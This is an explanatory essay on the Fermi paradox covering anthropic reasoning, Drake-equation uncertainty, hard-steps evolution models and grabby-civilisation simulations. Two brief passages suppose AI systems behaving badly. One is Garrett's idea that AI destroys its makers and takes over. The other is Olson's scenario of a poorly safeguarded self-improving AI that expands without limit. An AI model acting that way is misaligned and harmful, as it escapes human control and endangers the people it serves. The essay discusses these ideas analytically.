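### What an empty sky implies about speed and survival

In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) asked what we should conclude about our own prospects if a search finds nobody. They focused on two unknowns. One is $v$, the greatest practical speed of expansion, as a fraction of the speed of light. The other is $q$, the proportion of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand between galaxies, rather than dying out or staying at home.

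Suppose an average of $N$ expanding civilisations start in a past light cone like ours. If they start at random and expand at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light, the chance that none has reached a given place is $e^{-Nv^3}$. Slower expansion or fewer expanders would leave more empty places where civilisations like ours can arise.

Olson and Ord combine this with the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), the rule that a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers in our situation that it predicts. They also assume that we have almost no idea how often civilisations like ours appear, so that rates many powers of ten apart start out equally plausible. If $P(v)$ and $P(q)$ are the probabilities that someone gave to each value beforehand, the new ones are proportional to

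$$\frac{P(v)}{v^3}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{P(q)}{q}$$

Because speed is cubed, the SIA greatly changes estimates of it. Someone might find the arguments for two practical limits, 10 percent and 90 percent of the speed of light, equally convincing and give them even odds. Applying the SIA would change the odds to 729 to 1 in favor of the lower limit, a probability of about 99.9 percent.

But slow expanders are also the ones we should be able to see. Suppose astronomers carry out a survey that would detect a fraction $f$ of the expanders still on their way to us, and they find none. The new probabilities for speed are then proportional to

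$$\frac{P(v)}{v^3+f(1-v^3)}$$

A survey that could detect no expanders ($f=0$) leaves the listener's confidence in the lower speed at 99.9 percent. That confidence falls to 88 percent if the survey could detect one expander in ten, to 63 percent if it could detect half of them, and back to even odds if it could detect all of them. The odds return to even because the chance of a perfectly empty sky, $e^{-N(1-v^3)}$, multiplied by the chance that nobody has arrived, $e^{-Nv^3}$, is $e^{-N}$, which does not depend on speed. Olson and Ord do not estimate $f$ for the surveys astronomers have already done, and the strength of the prediction of low speeds depends heavily on it.

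Searching the sky cannot reverse the SIA's effect on our estimate of $q$. If you thought it equally likely that one in ten or nine in ten civilisations like ours go on to expand, the SIA would make you 90 percent confident in the lower figure, and no survey would change that. A search can tell us only that expanding civilisations are rare. Their number is the number of civilisations that reach our stage multiplied by the fraction of those that expand. Because we know so little about how many reach our stage, the search changes our estimate of that number and leaves our estimate of $q$ alone. If humanity began to expand, the update would exactly cancel the earlier one, but it would come too late to help us predict whether we would expand.

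Olson and Ord argue that a low $q$ is worrying even if most civilisations just prefer to stay at home. They reason that if $q$ is the product of several independent chances, such as surviving until the technology exists and then choosing to use it, the same correction applies to each of them. The argument therefore raises our estimate of every risk that all civilisations face before they expand, including extinction.

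These conclusions depend on the SIA, which many philosophers reject, and on our knowing almost nothing about civilisations like ours. If biologists found good evidence that such civilisations were common, an empty sky would count directly against $q$, whether or not we accept the SIA. The prediction about speed is easier to test. Olson and Ord expect unforeseen difficulties for Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to another star at 20 percent of the speed of light. If craft travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light came to look practical, as Armstrong and Sandberg's designs suggest they might, that would discredit the reasoning behind both this prediction and the pessimistic one about survival.

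### Explanations that leave room for others

Even if we see no loud civilisations, we may not be the first to expand. Others may be hiding, dormant or too quiet to see. Civilisations may also be common but fail before they can spread, in which case we could still be first, though others might follow before long.

In 1973, John Ball proposed the **zoo hypothesis**, which says that an advanced civilisation might be leaving Earth alone, as people leave a wildlife reserve alone. Hart objected that every species would have to respect the reserve forever, and that nobody had proposed a way to test the idea. The first objection is weaker if one old and powerful civilisation could enforce the rule on all the others. But that civilisation would also have to keep the stars looking untouched, or at least the ones we can examine closely. If the hypothesis is true, the case for our responsibility also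 changes, because that civilisation could use the galaxies we leave empty or stop us from taking them.

**The aestivation hypothesis** supposes that old civilisations are lying dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. But stars burn fuel in the meantime, so a civilisation that wanted as much energy as possible later would have a reason to interfere with them now. It would also want to keep latecomers away from its property. Ivliev adds that a civilisation can wait and still send out probes and archives that take few resources.

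**Quiet machine expansion** is harder to rule out. Ivliev calculates that a civilisation launching one small probe a year could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years in 10,000 years, not counting travel time. If each successful probe then built two or three more, there would be a million to a billion of them within a few million years. They would use little power and mostly lie dormant, so neither the Ĝ survey nor Project Hephaistos would detect them.

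Ivliev nevertheless concludes that no old civilisation capable of this arose within reach of us. He argues that once such probes are cheap, every civilisation is unlikely to refrain from sending them, and some should have ended up here. He suggests looking for them on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits, and acknowledges that such searches are underdeveloped. Hart's Fact A therefore holds for settlers, but we don't yet know whether it holds for machines the size of a suitcase, because a ten-kilogram object that has been switched off for a million years could be sitting on any of a vast number of asteroids.

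A billion machines spread across the galaxy would also all have to stay quiet for as long as they existed. Ivliev assumes that their makers could shut down any that did not, but an order might take tens of thousands of years to arrive, and a machine that copied itself freely could spread a long way in that time. Hart's question about the people of Vega then applies to every machine in the network. The longer the network has existed, the more surprising it would be if none of its machines had become loud.

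In 2024, the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that **AI may act as a filter**, developing so fast that it destroys civilisations before they can live securely on several planets. This would be a *Great Filter*, Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it rare for dead matter to become an expanding civilisation.

But this filter can explain an empty sky only if it stops the AI as well as its makers. An AI that destroyed a civilisation and then went looking for matter and energy would itself be an expanding civilisation, and we could see it as easily as any other. Garrett's proposal works if the disaster comes while the machines still depend on people for power and repairs. That might happen in a war fought with AI weapons, or if an AI killed everyone before it could run a chip factory. The proposal also works if the surviving AIs all stay at home, but then we would need to explain why every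 one of them does.

The filter would also have to be extremely reliable. If one civilisation per galaxy reaches our stage, Kipping's figures imply that fewer than one in 100,000 of them could lead to an expansion, whether by people, obedient machines or disobedient ones. Kipping told Universe Today that he finds it hard to imagine a future danger so potent. If far fewer civilisations reach our stage, the filter could be much less strict, but then AI is less needed to explain the empty sky.

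An empty sky is therefore poor evidence that AI usually destroys its makers. If AIs often took over from their makers and then spread, we would probably have seen some of them, provided they spread slowly enough and changed the regions they occupied.

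## How rare are civilisations that could expand?

Whether an empty sky needs a special explanation depends on how many civilisations we should have expected in the first place. Most estimates start from an equation by the astronomer Frank Drake for $N$, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

Here $R_*$ is the number of stars that form each year, $f_p$ the share of them with planets, and $n_e$ the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. Life begins on a share $f_l$ of the habitable planets, intelligence evolves on a share $f_i$ of the inhabited ones, and we could detect a share $f_c$ of the intelligent species, each for $L$ years. Multiplying the rate at which civilisations appear by the time they last gives the number present at any moment. For example, if ten people enter a shop every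 hour and each stays for half an hour, the shop has five customers in it on average.

Astronomers can measure the first factors reasonably well, but the later ones are mostly guesswork. Published estimates of $N$ range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

People usually pick a best guess for each factor and multiply. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this habit creates the paradox. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Multiplying the best guess of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

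If a computer draws each factor at random from its range, many times over, the galaxy comes out empty in 21 percent of cases. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounts for most of it. Half the draws give an expected number below nine, and about a quarter give less than one. A few low draws are hard to offset, because a factor can be a hundred times lower than its best guess but at most twice as high.

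Sandberg and his co-authors applied this to the real equation in two ways. In the first, they drew each factor at random from other researchers' published estimates. The median result was 100 civilisations, but 30 percent of the results were below one, and they treat that share as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. In 10 percent of cases, the number was so low that we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

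In the second, they chose the ranges themselves. For most factors, they gave equal weight to every power of ten within a range, such as 100 to 10 billion years for $L$. For the origin of life, they imagined a chemical accident that happens at some rate $\lambda$ in each unit of volume and time, so that with a volume $V$ of suitable chemicals and a time $t$,

$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates how often life begins on a habitable planet from the time available, the volume where the right chemistry could happen, and the rate at which life begins in a given volume and time. The time is uncertain by a factor of about a thousand. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 powers of ten, because the right chemistry might need a thin film on warm rock rather than a whole ocean. The rate is even more uncertain. For comparison, the paper considers a protein that tries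 out its possible shapes at random, which would need more than $10^{200}$ times the age of the universe to find the right one. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured those that do, but before life began there was no evolution to help. The paper therefore describes the number of origins of life per habitable planet by a bell curve over powers of ten, centred on one origin, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

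The average is now 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, and the median is 0.32. The table shows the resulting chances of being alone, first without evidence from the sky and then with one kind of evidence added at a time.

| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| The authors' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
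| Own ranges, and nobody found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Own ranges, and nobody within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| Own ranges, and no galaxy-wide energy use in the Ĝ survey | 66% | 54% |
| Own ranges, and nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row is the most striking but the least secure, because it relies on Hart's argument without correcting for the selection effect that weakens that argument.

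Sandberg and his co-authors argue that the second method's result holds even under large changes to its inputs, in reply to the objection that it comes from the 50 powers of ten. If they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, they still get a 41 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and 32 percent for the observable universe. Making life ten billion times easier to start has only a minor effect.

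This answers the objection that the curve is centred in the wrong place, but not the objection that it is too wide. The curve gives a 34 percent chance that life starts on fewer than one habitable planet in $10^{20}$. Moving the centre up by ten powers of ten lowers that to 27 percent, but cutting the standard deviation from 50 powers of ten to ten lowers it to 2 percent. The figures for the observable universe therefore depend heavily on the guessed width. The claim about our own galaxy requires a much weaker assumption. Even the narrower curve leaves a 16 percent chance that life starts on fewer than one planet in ten billion, which would make an empty galaxy unsurprising. To be confident that we have company in the Milky Way, we would have to know that life starts fairly easily, and nobody has shown that yet.

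### Is the improbable part behind us?

Hanson's Great Filter could consist of several obstacles. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) reviews his list of nine steps, which includes the origin of life and the first simple cells and ends with a civilisation that settles the galaxy. Humanity has reached the eighth.

In his blog post *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson estimates that grabby civilisations arise about once per million galaxies, or once per $10^{17}$ stars if each galaxy has 100 billion. If only one star in $10^{17}$ ever produces a civilisation as advanced as ours, the step from there to expansion could be easy. But if one star in $10^{10}$ does, there would have been about ten such civilisations in every galaxy, and only one in ten million of them would go on to expand. Our own chance of expanding would then be very low, whether because of war, AI or something nobody has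 thought of.

Sandberg and his co-authors think that the improbable steps towards a detectable civilisation are probably behind us. Finding no sign of other civilisations lowers our estimate of every factor in Drake's equation, but it lowers the most uncertain factors most. In their calculation, the median for the origin of life falls by a factor of between 7 and $10^{37}$, depending on the observation, while the median lifetime of civilisations falls by at most about half. They add that this conclusion would fail if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the share of civilisations that become detectable turned out to be radically uncertain.

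Olson and Ord reached a gloomier conclusion from the same silence because they used the SIA, which makes the past steps look easy and so leaves more of the filter for the future. Someone who rejects the SIA lacks this reason to think the past steps were easy. The history of life on Earth also provides evidence about how hard those steps were.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed a coincidence. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in all. Evolution and nuclear fusion have little to do with each other, so these two times could easily have differed by a factor of a million.

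Carter considered three explanations. If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a star lasts, we would expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match would be a coincidence. But if it usually takes far longer than any star lasts, most planets never produce intelligent life, and the few that do must do so before their star dies. Observers on those planets would probably have a long history behind them, as we do.

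To see why, suppose that evolution has to complete $n$ hard steps in order, meaning stages that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Let the first take $a_1$ years on average, the second $a_2$ years, and so on, while only $T$ years are available. In a short interval $dt$, the chance of completing the first step is $dt/a_1$. The chance that the steps happen at around the times $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n$ is therefore close to

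$$\frac{dt_1}{a_1}\cdot\frac{dt_2}{a_2}\cdots\frac{dt_n}{a_n}$$

The times themselves do not appear in this expression except as small intervals, so every set of dates in the right order is equally likely. Adding up all such sets within $T$ years gives $T^n/n!$, and the chance of completing everything in time is

$$P \approx \frac{T^n}{n!\,a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}$$

A planet that stays habitable twice as long has twice the chance of success if there is one hard step, and 64 times the chance if there are six.

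The same reasoning gives the spacing. On a planet where all the steps succeed, their dates fall like $n$ points thrown at random onto a line of length $T$. The points cut the line into $n+1$ pieces, counting the piece left over at the end. No piece has any reason to be longer than another, so each has an average length of

$$\frac{T}{n+1}$$

Even if one hard step usually takes 100 billion years and another 100 trillion, they take equally long on average on the lucky planets where both happen. We can therefore use the spacing between steps to estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

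Researchers have used the same mathematical model in medicine since 1953, and it works well there. A cell usually needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, and the risk of cancer rises with a power of age, as the model predicts. This doesn't settle whether evolution works the same way.

Carter originally allowed for only one or two hard steps, because he thought that life on Earth had another five billion years or so. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would end complex life in about one billion, and Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, revised his count. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, make the estimate from two gaps. They take a window of 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion left at the end and about 0.4 billion between the time Earth became habitable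 and the first life:

$$\frac{5.4}{n+1}=1.1 \;\Rightarrow\; n\approx 3.9 \qquad\qquad \frac{5.4}{n+1}=0.4 \;\Rightarrow\; n\approx 12.5$$

The two answers may differ only because a single gap is a poor guide to the average. With six hard steps, 25 percent of successful planets would have at least 1.1 billion years left, and 37 percent would have completed the first step within 0.4 billion years. Hanson and his co-authors take six as a cautious middle value. The second estimate also assumes that the origin of life was a hard step. If life starts easily, its early appearance is not evidence about $n$.

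### How hard were the steps?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead fixed the list of evolutionary steps and estimated how long each would usually take. Their longest list consists of the origin of life, complex cells with a nucleus (which make up all plants and animals), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. For each step, they first gave equal probability to every power of ten between the doubling time of fast bacteria and $10^{19}$ years. They then updated these estimates using dates from the fossil record, correcting for the fact that nobody is around to observe the planets where a step failed.

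Combinations in which a planet like Earth has more than a 1 percent chance of producing intelligence had 18 percent of the weight before the dates were used and 0.03 percent afterwards. The weight on chances below one in $10^{24}$, low enough that we might be alone in the observable universe, rose from 29 to 89 percent.

Such a large shift is possible because the dates are evidence against fast steps but not against slow ones. A step that usually takes 100 million years would hardly ever take two billion. But observers can't use the dates to tell a step that usually takes a trillion years from one that usually takes a quintillion, because they exist only where the step happened in time. Nearly all the probability assigned to the fast end of the range therefore moves to the slow end.

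How rare intelligence looks therefore depends on how far the slow end of the range extends, and we can't determine that from fossils. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors calculated how much they would have to shorten the range to weaken their result. With three steps, they would have to rule out in advance any average time above 40 billion years just to get a 10 percent probability that a planet like Earth has more than a one in ten chance of producing intelligence. They consider that restriction unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about these events.

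The SIA would overturn the result, because it gives more weight to step times on which intelligence evolves often. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors leave open whether the rule is correct. They call its implications poorly understood and point out that it makes an enormous or infinite universe almost certain before any astronomical observations. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) uses the fact that we exist in a less extreme way. For the origin of life, it weights each possible rate $\lambda$ by the chance $1-e^{-N\lambda T}$ that life starts on at least one of $N$ planets within time $T$. This rules out rates so low that there would be no life anywhere, but it gives a crowded universe hardly any advantage over one with a few inhabited planets.

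### A slow planet instead of unlikely steps

Carter could think of no reason for our arrival to be greatly delayed if intelligence evolves easily. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose one in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They argue that Earth's surface was unsuitable for complex life for most of its history, and that each stage of evolution may have followed fairly predictably once conditions allowed it.

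Oxygen is their main example. The air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and complex cells probably could not have evolved before then. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, which the air reached reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of Earth's history to date had passed. On this view, humans appeared late because they could not have lived much earlier.

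Many supporters of hard steps infer that if an event happened only once, it was improbable. Mills and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without a trace. For example, plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. The first lineage to take a step may also fill the available space and keep out later ones. Or it may destroy the conditions it started from. Photosynthetic life did this by filling the air with oxygen, which would have prevented the chemistry that led to the first cells.

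Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. Hanson grants that any single step might have been delayed until the environment was right. But the steps are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, with gaps similar to the time Earth has left, and he regards this as a remarkable coincidence unless there were many hard steps. He also argues that if planets like Earth predictably produce life like ours, something else has to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations.

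The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. Hard steps have equal gaps on average, but individual gaps vary a lot. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans, and the longest gap is only two to three times the shortest. Four or five random gaps would be that even at most one time in ten, so the hard-steps model does not predict such regularity either. Researchers may also have contributed to the regularity by using spacing as a test when choosing candidates.

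Hanson's point about the sky is stronger, although Mills and colleagues answer that astronomers have searched very little of it. They also allow that planets with suitable starting conditions, such as mass and composition, might be rare. That would explain an empty sky without any hard steps in biology. Whether the obstacle was biology or geology would make little difference to who else might expand.

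If photosynthesis was an unlikely step, complex life needed luck as well as time for oxygen to build up. Watson (2025) combines these explanations in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. He argues that photosynthesis and complex cells were hard steps, and that each then took hundreds of millions of years to change the planet enough for the next step. If these delays add up to $\Delta$ years, only $T-\Delta$ years are left for waiting on chance, and the average gap becomes $(T-\Delta)/(n+1)$. Setting this gap equal to the 1.14 billion years left in a window of 5.7 billion years gives four hard steps if there were no delays. Delays of 1.5 billion years reduce the estimate to between two and three, including the origin of humans. Fewer hard steps would not necessarily make civilisations more common, since a single step could be hard enough to leave us alone.

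Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested a version of the oxygen argument too. They assumed that the last two steps could not begin until there was enough oxygen, which makes both look much quicker. Even then, they found a probability of more than 60 percent that the chance of intelligence is below one in a trillion. This partly reflects their very wide starting range, but it shows that a late start alone cannot prove that the later steps were easy.

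### What would settle it

Evidence about the first step has improved recently. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, used genetic differences and fossils to estimate when the ancestor of all known life lived, and arrived at 4.2 billion years ago. That is only about 200 million years after the first oceans. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, calculated what this implies. With a window of $T$ years and life present after $t$ years, the odds that life starts quickly rather than slowly are at least

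$$\frac{T}{2t} = \frac{5.3}{2\times 0.204} \approx 13$$

to one, if we considered both equally likely beforehand. The number is easy to understand. If life and intelligence were both hard steps, the first would come this early on only about one successful planet in thirteen, whereas a fast process would always be this early. The oldest fossils, from 3.7 billion years ago, give odds of only 3.8 to one. Kipping notes that the new date may not hold up, and that planets like the early Earth may be rare anyway.

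The date depends on the method. *The evolution and spread of sulfur cycling enzymes reflect the redox state* reports ages of 4.48, 4.05 and 3.93 billion years from three versions of the genetic clock. The oldest predates the oceans in Kipping's calculation, and the other two would lower his odds to about 7 to 1 and 6 to 1, respectively.

The odds also fall if there were more hard steps later. Kipping treats everything from the first life to intelligence as one stage. If that stage contained three hard steps, the origin of life would be the first of four and would tend to come earlier. The same calculation would then give odds of about 7 to 1, or about 5 to 1 with five later steps. The early date is therefore moderate evidence that life starts easily on planets like Earth, but it leaves open whether life usually develops further.

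A second, independent origin of life would be much better evidence. It would rule out extremely long waiting times for life to begin, just as the dozens of separate origins of multicellular life show that multicellularity in general is not astronomically hard. Biologists might find a second origin on Earth or Mars. Because rocks travel between the two planets, they would have to show that Martian life was not related to ours. Laboratory work could also help by finding an easy chemical route to the first cells, or an easy way for one cell to start living inside another.

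For the later steps, the most promising test is to look for oxygen on planets around other stars. Watson predicts that astronomers may find many worlds with simple microbes but almost certainly none with an atmosphere like ours, because oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step. Mills and colleagues predict that oxygen will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Sunlight and rocks can produce some oxygen without life, so astronomers would also look for a gas such as methane, which oxygen would destroy unless something kept replacing it.

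If many planets had both gases, life elsewhere would seem much more likely, but our own future might look worse. Each past step that turns out to be easy leaves more of the Great Filter to later steps. Hanson points out that if civilisations like ours are common, an enormous obstacle must still lie ahead of us, unless visible expansion is impossible.

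## Are we early, and when would we meet other expanding civilisations?

Hard steps affect when civilisations appear as well as how many there are. Because a planet's chance of completing $n$ of them grows as the $n$-th power of its habitable time, the longest-lived planets should produce most civilisations, and those planets are still near the start of their habitable lifetimes. Hanson and colleagues point out that this makes it odd that we appeared so early. They explain it by supposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, and use that assumption to estimate how far away other civilisations are and when we would meet them.

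### A strangely early date

About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, and the smallest will shine roughly two thousand times as long as it will. If a civilisation takes six hard steps to evolve, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce one. Planets around small stars could therefore produce nearly all the civilisations there will ever be, even if they are poor places for life.

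Take planets that stay habitable for $L$ billion years. Even if they had all formed at the Big Bang, the share of their civilisations that would have appeared by now is only

$$\left(\frac{13.8}{L}\right)^n$$

For planets that last 50 billion years, this is 28 percent with one hard step, 2 percent with three and 0.04 percent with six.

Hanson and colleagues made a fuller calculation, in which stars form at different dates and planets last for different lengths of time. Civilisations then appear at time $t$ at the rate

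$$\alpha(t)=q\int_0^{\min(t,\,M)} s^{n-1}\,R(t-s)\,\bigl[H(M)-H(s)\bigr]\,ds$$

$s$ is the age of a planet at time $t$, and $s^{n-1}$ is proportional to the rate at which planets of that age complete the last hard step. $R(t-s)$ is the rate at which suitable stars formed when those planets did. The bracket keeps only the planets that are still habitable, where $H$ is the cumulative distribution of planet lifetimes and $M$ is the longest lifetime allowed. The constant $q$ makes the total equal 1.

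They conclude that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless $n$ is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. This exception is too narrow. By their own figures, if there are six hard steps and planets stay habitable for at most 10 billion years, up to 10.6 percent of advanced life could have appeared by now, which would make us early but not astonishingly so. If some planets last for more than a trillion years, we are among the first 1 percent in nearly every version they tried.

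### A deadline set by others

Calculations like this assume that one civilisation's birth doesn't affect another's. Hanson and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, grabby civilisations spread in every direction at a common speed and keep their territory unless another grabby civilisation takes it. No civilisation like ours can arise inside that territory. Once they hold everything, long-lived planets can no longer produce the later civilisations that would have made us look early, so a birth 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang may be ordinary among the births that do happen.

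The model has three unknowns, and each has its own piece of evidence.

Hanson and colleagues use today's date to estimate the birth rate of grabby civilisations. In a region that nobody has claimed, the chance that one has arisen by time $t$ grows as $(t/k)^n$, where a smaller $k$ means more frequent births. They assume that we have some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that today is therefore a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. For $n$ of 3 or more, this gives the birth rate to within a factor of about two.

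We see no other grabby civilisations, which suggests that they expand quickly. In the model, others already hold between a third and a half of the universe when a typical grabby civilisation is born, and any territory in view would usually look far wider than the full moon. Fast expanders are hard to see coming, as the earlier calculation of warning times showed, so the empty sky is best explained by speeds above half that of light. Speeds below a third of the speed of light fit the evidence very badly.

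Hanson and colleagues estimate the power $n$ from Earth's history. Their middle value is 6, and they consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible. The best value is usually somewhat higher for a region the size of a galaxy, which contains planets of many ages, than for a single planet.

Only $n$ affects the shape of the resulting pattern. Halving the speed halves the distances between civilisations, and changing $k$ stretches or shrinks the whole history.

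### From birth to meeting

A one-dimensional version of the model is simple enough to solve by hand. Imagine space as a line with civilisations at equal distances along it. They are all born at time $x$, and their fronts meet at time 1. When could newcomers be born on the same line? Before $x$, all of it is open to them. After $x$, the open share shrinks steadily to nothing, and at time $t$ it is $(1-t)/(1-x)$. On open ground, births come at a rate proportional to $t^{n-1}$. Adding them up before and after $x$, with $r$ as the share of newcomers born before $x$, gives

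$$\frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{x^n}{n}=\frac{1}{1-x}\left(\frac{1-x^n}{n}-\frac{1-x^{n+1}}{n+1}\right)$$

Hanson and colleagues chose $r$ for each $n$ so that the answer would match their one-dimensional computer simulations, so the formula illustrates the model without testing it. For $n=4$, they found that $r$ is about 0.61, which gives

$$0.64\cdot\frac{x^4}{4}=\frac{1}{1-x}\left(\frac{1-x^4}{4}-\frac{1-x^5}{5}\right)$$

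At $x=0.80$, both sides equal about 0.066. The civilisations are born at 0.80 and meet at 1, so the time between their birth and their meeting is a quarter of the time before their birth.

That quarter is in model time, which is measured by how far light travels across a map of the galaxies that does not stretch as space expands. Light crosses less of this map each year, so each year adds less model time than the last. Hanson and colleagues mostly assume that the scale factor grows as $t^{2/3}$, as it did when matter dominated the universe, and the age of the universe then grows as the cube of model time. An extra quarter of model time multiplies the age by $1.25^3$, or about 1.95, so civilisations born today would meet in about 13 billion years.

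But a power of 4 in model time is only 4/3 in ordinary time, well below the plausible range. For a power of 24, which is 8 in ordinary time, $r$ is about 0.88. The formula gives $x$ as about 0.99, and civilisations born today would meet in roughly 440 million years. With more hard steps, births cluster just before the deadline and neighbours meet sooner.

### An empty region in a half-full universe

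The full simulations use three dimensions. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. This table gives their detailed figures for two cases, with each range covering the middle half of civilisations.

| | Half the speed of light, $n=6$ | Three-quarters of the speed of light, $n=12$ |
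|---|---|---|
| Age of the universe at birth | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years |
| Time from birth to meeting a neighbour | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |
| Width of the largest neighbour in the sky at birth | 8 to 52 degrees | 0 to 18 degrees |

In the slower case, at least three-quarters of new grabby civilisations can already see a neighbour whose territory looks at least about 15 times as wide as the full moon. An empty sky like ours would be unusual in that case, so it is evidence for the faster one.

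If the model is right, we are first in our region but far from first in the universe. Thousands of expansions may already be under way in places whose light has not reached us. We could still be the first to expand in the sense defined at the start, which covers only our past light cone. We would be first to arrive in only a small part of what we could otherwise reach. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, a territory of 100,000 to 30 million galaxies has a radius of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light years and fills less than a thousandth of the volume of the reachable universe. Schmidhuber's guess that we are first within a few hundred million light years fits the model fairly well, but his remark that a war here might affect the development of the entire universe does not.

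The meeting times assume that we expand too. If we stayed at home, the nearest front would cover the whole distance, which takes twice as long in model time, so the range of 200 million to 2 billion years would become roughly 400 million to 4 billion. It would then be false to assume that nobody else will come for a very long time, at least for the galaxies around us.

### Bad odds for quiet neighbours

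Grabby civilisations presumably start out like ours, and most civilisations like ours may never become grabby. Let $p$ be the share that do. A low $p$ means many quiet civilisations for each grabby one, and Hanson and colleagues work out how low it must be before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation, assuming that each lasts a million years:

- below about one in 1,000, for one whose signals could be reaching us now from anywhere in the universe
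- below about one in 10,000, for one that existed at any time in our galaxy's past
- below about one in 10 million, for one active in our galaxy now

If humanity has the same chance of expanding as every other civilisation, then hoping to find others nearby conflicts with hoping that we will expand. Someone who expects to find the ruins of another civilisation in the Milky Way should put humanity's chance of expanding at less than one in 10,000. In a Twitter poll Hanson ran, the median estimate of this chance was about one in 2.5.

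The figure of one in 10,000 for our galaxy's past should probably be even lower. Hanson and colleagues assume that an average galaxy has 100 million stars, so they count the Milky Way as a thousand galaxies. They also assume 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light years), and together these assumptions give too few stars. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) uses measurements of the mass in stars that imply about 140 times as many. Our galaxy's share of all stars is then 140 times smaller, which lowers the figure to less than one in a million.

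### Olson's bubbles

The physicist S. Jay Olson had modelled the same process before, in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). He used the mathematics of a phase transition, in which bubbles of a new state appear at random and grow until they fill all of space. In his model, a thin shell of probes leads each civilisation's expansion, and visible engineering follows after a delay. If the probes are fast enough and the delay is long enough, nobody can see the expansion from a distance before it arrives.

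In Olson's account, most expanding civilisations want more resources than their home can offer, but he also considers expansion that begins by accident. In that scenario, someone switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal such as "maximize performance" and too few safeguards, and the AI has no reason to stop expanding at the edge of its planet or its galaxy.

In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion*, Olson (2015) used the date humanity arose to estimate how common expanding civilisations are, as Hanson and colleagues did later. If $f(t)$ is the rate at which expanders appear and $g(t)$ is the share of the universe that is still empty, the dates at which civilisations arise in untouched galaxies are distributed as $f(t)\,g(t)$. If expanders appear often, $g$ falls early, leaving few empty galaxies where later civilisations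 could arise. Olson tried 81 scenarios, combining nine expansion speeds, three histories of how often civilisations arise, and three dates for humanity (average, or one or two standard deviations late). In nearly all of them, we would have to look at least 250 million light years away before expecting to see one galaxy-spanning civilisation. If expanders move at 90 percent of the speed of light, the expected number visible is below one, however far we look.

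A later version, in Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), has only two parameters, the speed of expansion and the rate at which expanding civilisations appear.

In Olson's 2015 scenarios, humanity is not surprisingly early, because he assumes that a planet produces a civilisation within about 6 billion years or not at all. He works out what the date of our appearance would imply if expanding civilisations exist. Hanson and colleagues also treat that date as evidence that such civilisations exist, which is a much bolder claim and the one most of their critics attack. Olson's more cautious kind of estimate can still hold if that claim is wrong.

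### Are small stars habitable?

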